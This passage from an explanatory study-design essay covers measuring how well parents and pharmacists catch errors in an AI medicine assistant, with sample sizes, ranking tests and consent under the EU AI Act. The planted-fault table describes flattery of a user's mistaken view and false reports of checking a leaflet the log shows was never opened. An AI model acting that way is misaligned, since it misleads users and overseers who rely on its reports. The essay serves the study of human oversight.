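| Parents | 60% | 37% |

A company that tested only pharmacists in the test condition would expect a catch rate of 80%, but the rate for parents using the product would be 37%. The pharmacists' own rate falls by 30 points in the use condition, so only 13 points of the 43-point gap are due to parents being worse than pharmacists at the same job. In the test condition, the groups differ by 20 points. Without all four figures, the company might spend money on educating parents when changing the product would help more.

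If the condition made a large difference, a further round could vary the rarity of faults, the information and the instructions separately.

The researchers would plant three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The assistant gives too short a gap between doses | The participant rejects or corrects the answer |
| Sycophancy | The assistant endorses a mistaken opinion that the participant gave earlier | The participant doesn't act on the endorsement, or objects to it |
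| False report | The assistant says it checked the leaflet, but its log shows that it never opened it | The participant rejects the report or checks the leaflet |

Sycophancy is the hardest behavior to test fairly. Few pharmacists believe that a high fever calls for a double dose, so an assistant can't flatter most of them by agreeing with that belief. The researchers would need a subject on which both pharmacists and ordinary users make mistakes, such as home repairs. They should also compare the flattering answer with an equally warm one that corrects the participant.

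For the false reports, half of the participants in each group should be able to open the log, whichever condition they are in. The difference between the two halves would show how much access to the log matters. Planted false reports may be easier to spot than those that training has made persuasive, so the researchers should include some false reports that occurred in earlier use.

Some parents should write their own questions, because users in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms. The researchers could then insert an error into the assistant's real answer, and a pharmacist who isn't taking part could confirm that the altered answer is wrong. The scoring must also allow for what only the parent knows, such as which medicines the child has already had.

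The parents would then use the assistant at home for three months. Before they start, the researchers should publish two forecasts of the parents' catch rate at home, one based on the pharmacists' results in the test condition and the other on the parents' results in the use condition. If the second forecast is no more accurate than the first, testing ordinary users in this way would add little to an expert test.

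Suppose 370 parents each ask five questions a week for 12 weeks, and 1% of the answers are wrong. That gives 22,200 answers with about 222 errors, enough to measure a 40% catch rate to within about six points. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 370 hours to find all the errors. Checking a random 5,000 answers would take 83 hours, but would find only about 50 errors and widen the margin to about 14 points.

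The pharmacist must choose answers at random instead of starting with complaints, since complaints leave out errors that nobody noticed. The researchers would also have to ask parents what they did, because a parent who distrusts an answer and phones a pharmacy has caught the error, but the assistant's records won't show it.

The results could support any of the four views about expert tests:

| Result | View it would support |
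|---|---|
| Parents catch fewer errors than pharmacists in both conditions, and the same systems are hardest for both | Experts mark the ceiling |
| Parents do much worse when they write their own questions, or find different systems hardest | Users do a different task |
| Pharmacists do hardly better than parents in the use condition | People watch reliable machines badly |
| The three months at home reveal kinds of fault that the tests did not include | Use finds what testers miss |

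More than one of these could be true. For example, pharmacists might catch more errors than parents do, while everyday use still reveals faults that nobody thought to plant.

### How many people, and which ones

If each participant sees one planted error, the number of people needed to measure a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a catch rate of 40% and a margin of five percentage points, the study would need about 370 parents. If each parent were given five errors, it would need fewer parents, but more than a fifth as many (74), because a parent who misses one error is more likely to miss others. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.2, the study would need about 133 parents.

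Pharmacists are harder to recruit, so the researchers might accept a wider margin for them. About 60 pharmacists would be enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within ten points. The margin for the difference between the two groups would then be about 11 points. That is enough to detect a 40-point gap, but not to tell a 5-point gap from no gap.

The study takes longer if errors are as rare as they are in real use. If one answer in 100 is wrong, 370 parents have to read 37,000 answers to see one error each. At a minute per answer, that takes each parent an hour and 40 minutes. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, it would take nearly 17 hours. The researchers could instead show different parents sets of answers with error rates of 50%, 10% and 1% and see how quickly the catch rate falls as errors get rarer. This would show how strong the rare-target effect is, though estimating the catch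 rate for even rarer errors would still involve some guesswork.

It also matters which parents take part. In this invented example, parents who know more about medicines catch more errors:

| Knowledge of medicines | Share of parents | Catch rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
| Some | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| None | 60% | 25% | 15 points |
| All parents | 100% | | 37% |

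The overall rate is 37% whether pharmacists score 75% or 95%. But a study that attracts mostly parents interested in medicine, with 40% in the top group, 40% in the middle and 20% in the bottom, will report 53%. A study of 15 parents might include only one or two who know the subject well, or none.

A company that measures each group separately can recalculate the result for other customers. If 5% of people in a new market have good knowledge, 20% have some and 75% have none, the expected catch rate is about 32%. This assumes that people with the same level of knowledge behave alike in both markets. The estimate for the smallest group would also be rough, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, because only 37 of the 370 parents would be in it.

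### Comparing several systems

A study of one assistant can test the level and ceiling claims, but the ranking claim needs several systems, and five is a small number for this. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in 120 and be exact opposites equally often. The usual two-sided test counts both outcomes, which gives a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%.

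If experts and users disagree about one pair of neighbouring systems, the probability rises to 10/120, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit. So with five systems, only a perfect match passes the test. A near match would still be encouraging, but the study couldn't rule out chance. With six systems, the result would still pass if the two groups disagreed about one of the 15 pairs, and with eight, if they disagreed about five of the 28.

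Measurement error makes a perfect match less likely even if the ranking claim is true. If parents' true catch rates are 40% of one system's errors and 45% of another's, and a separate group of 370 parents tests each system, the measured rates will be in the wrong order about 8% of the time. With 60 pharmacists per system and true rates of 80% and 85%, this will happen almost a quarter of the time. Having the same people judge several systems would make wrong orderings less common but require more time from each person.

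Researchers could also rank the planted errors. A set of 50 errors would show much more precisely whether pharmacists and parents miss the same ones. It would not directly show whether experts can rank whole products, because one product may make many more of the difficult errors than another.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

Researchers should not show a parent a dangerous dose recommendation to see whether the parent notices. Errors that are less harmful still raise a problem of consent. Parents can't agree to the risk unless they are told that a wrong answer is coming, and once told, they will look for it.

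Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release if the national authority has approved their test plan. Approval can be automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can normally last up to six months and may be extended by another six. Any ethical review that the law requires still applies.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, participants must give informed consent before testing. Under *Article 60*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that such safeguards are needed because of the tests' possible effects on individuals.

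One compromise is to tell participants that some outputs over the next few months will contain deliberate faults, without saying which, and that the researchers will prevent any harm. Participants may be more suspicious at first, then forget the warning if the faults are rare. To measure the warning's effect, researchers could give it to a random half of the participants in a simulated version of the study, where mistakes have no consequences.

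The researchers can keep their promise only if they can step in before anyone acts on a fault. This is easiest with AI agents. An assistant that orders medicines could show a wrong order but never send it, much as Anthropic displayed dangerous commands without running them.

Advice is different, because a parent can read an answer, put down the phone and measure out the dose. For questions like this, researchers have to use other methods:

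| Substitute | How it avoids harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | No real child takes the medicine | Parents may check less carefully than they would for their own child |
| Harmless faults in real use, such as a wrong date for a leaflet | The mistake has no serious consequences | People may ignore mistakes that don't matter |
| Real errors in the assistant's records | The researchers add no errors of their own | Errors are rare, and experts have to find them |

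The effects of flattery are also hard to undo. If an assistant tells someone they were right in a quarrel with their sister, they may not make the apology they otherwise would have, even after researchers explain the flattery. Researchers could use invented conflicts or unimportant opinions instead, but people may accept correction more easily when they have little at stake.

Studying real errors raises its own ethical problem. If a pharmacist checking the records finds a dangerous answer that a parent has just received, the researchers have to warn the parent at once, so they will never know whether the parent would have caught the error. Leaving such cases out limits the catch rate to less dangerous errors, while counting them as missed may make it too low. The researchers should report how many times they stepped in and calculate the catch rate both ways.
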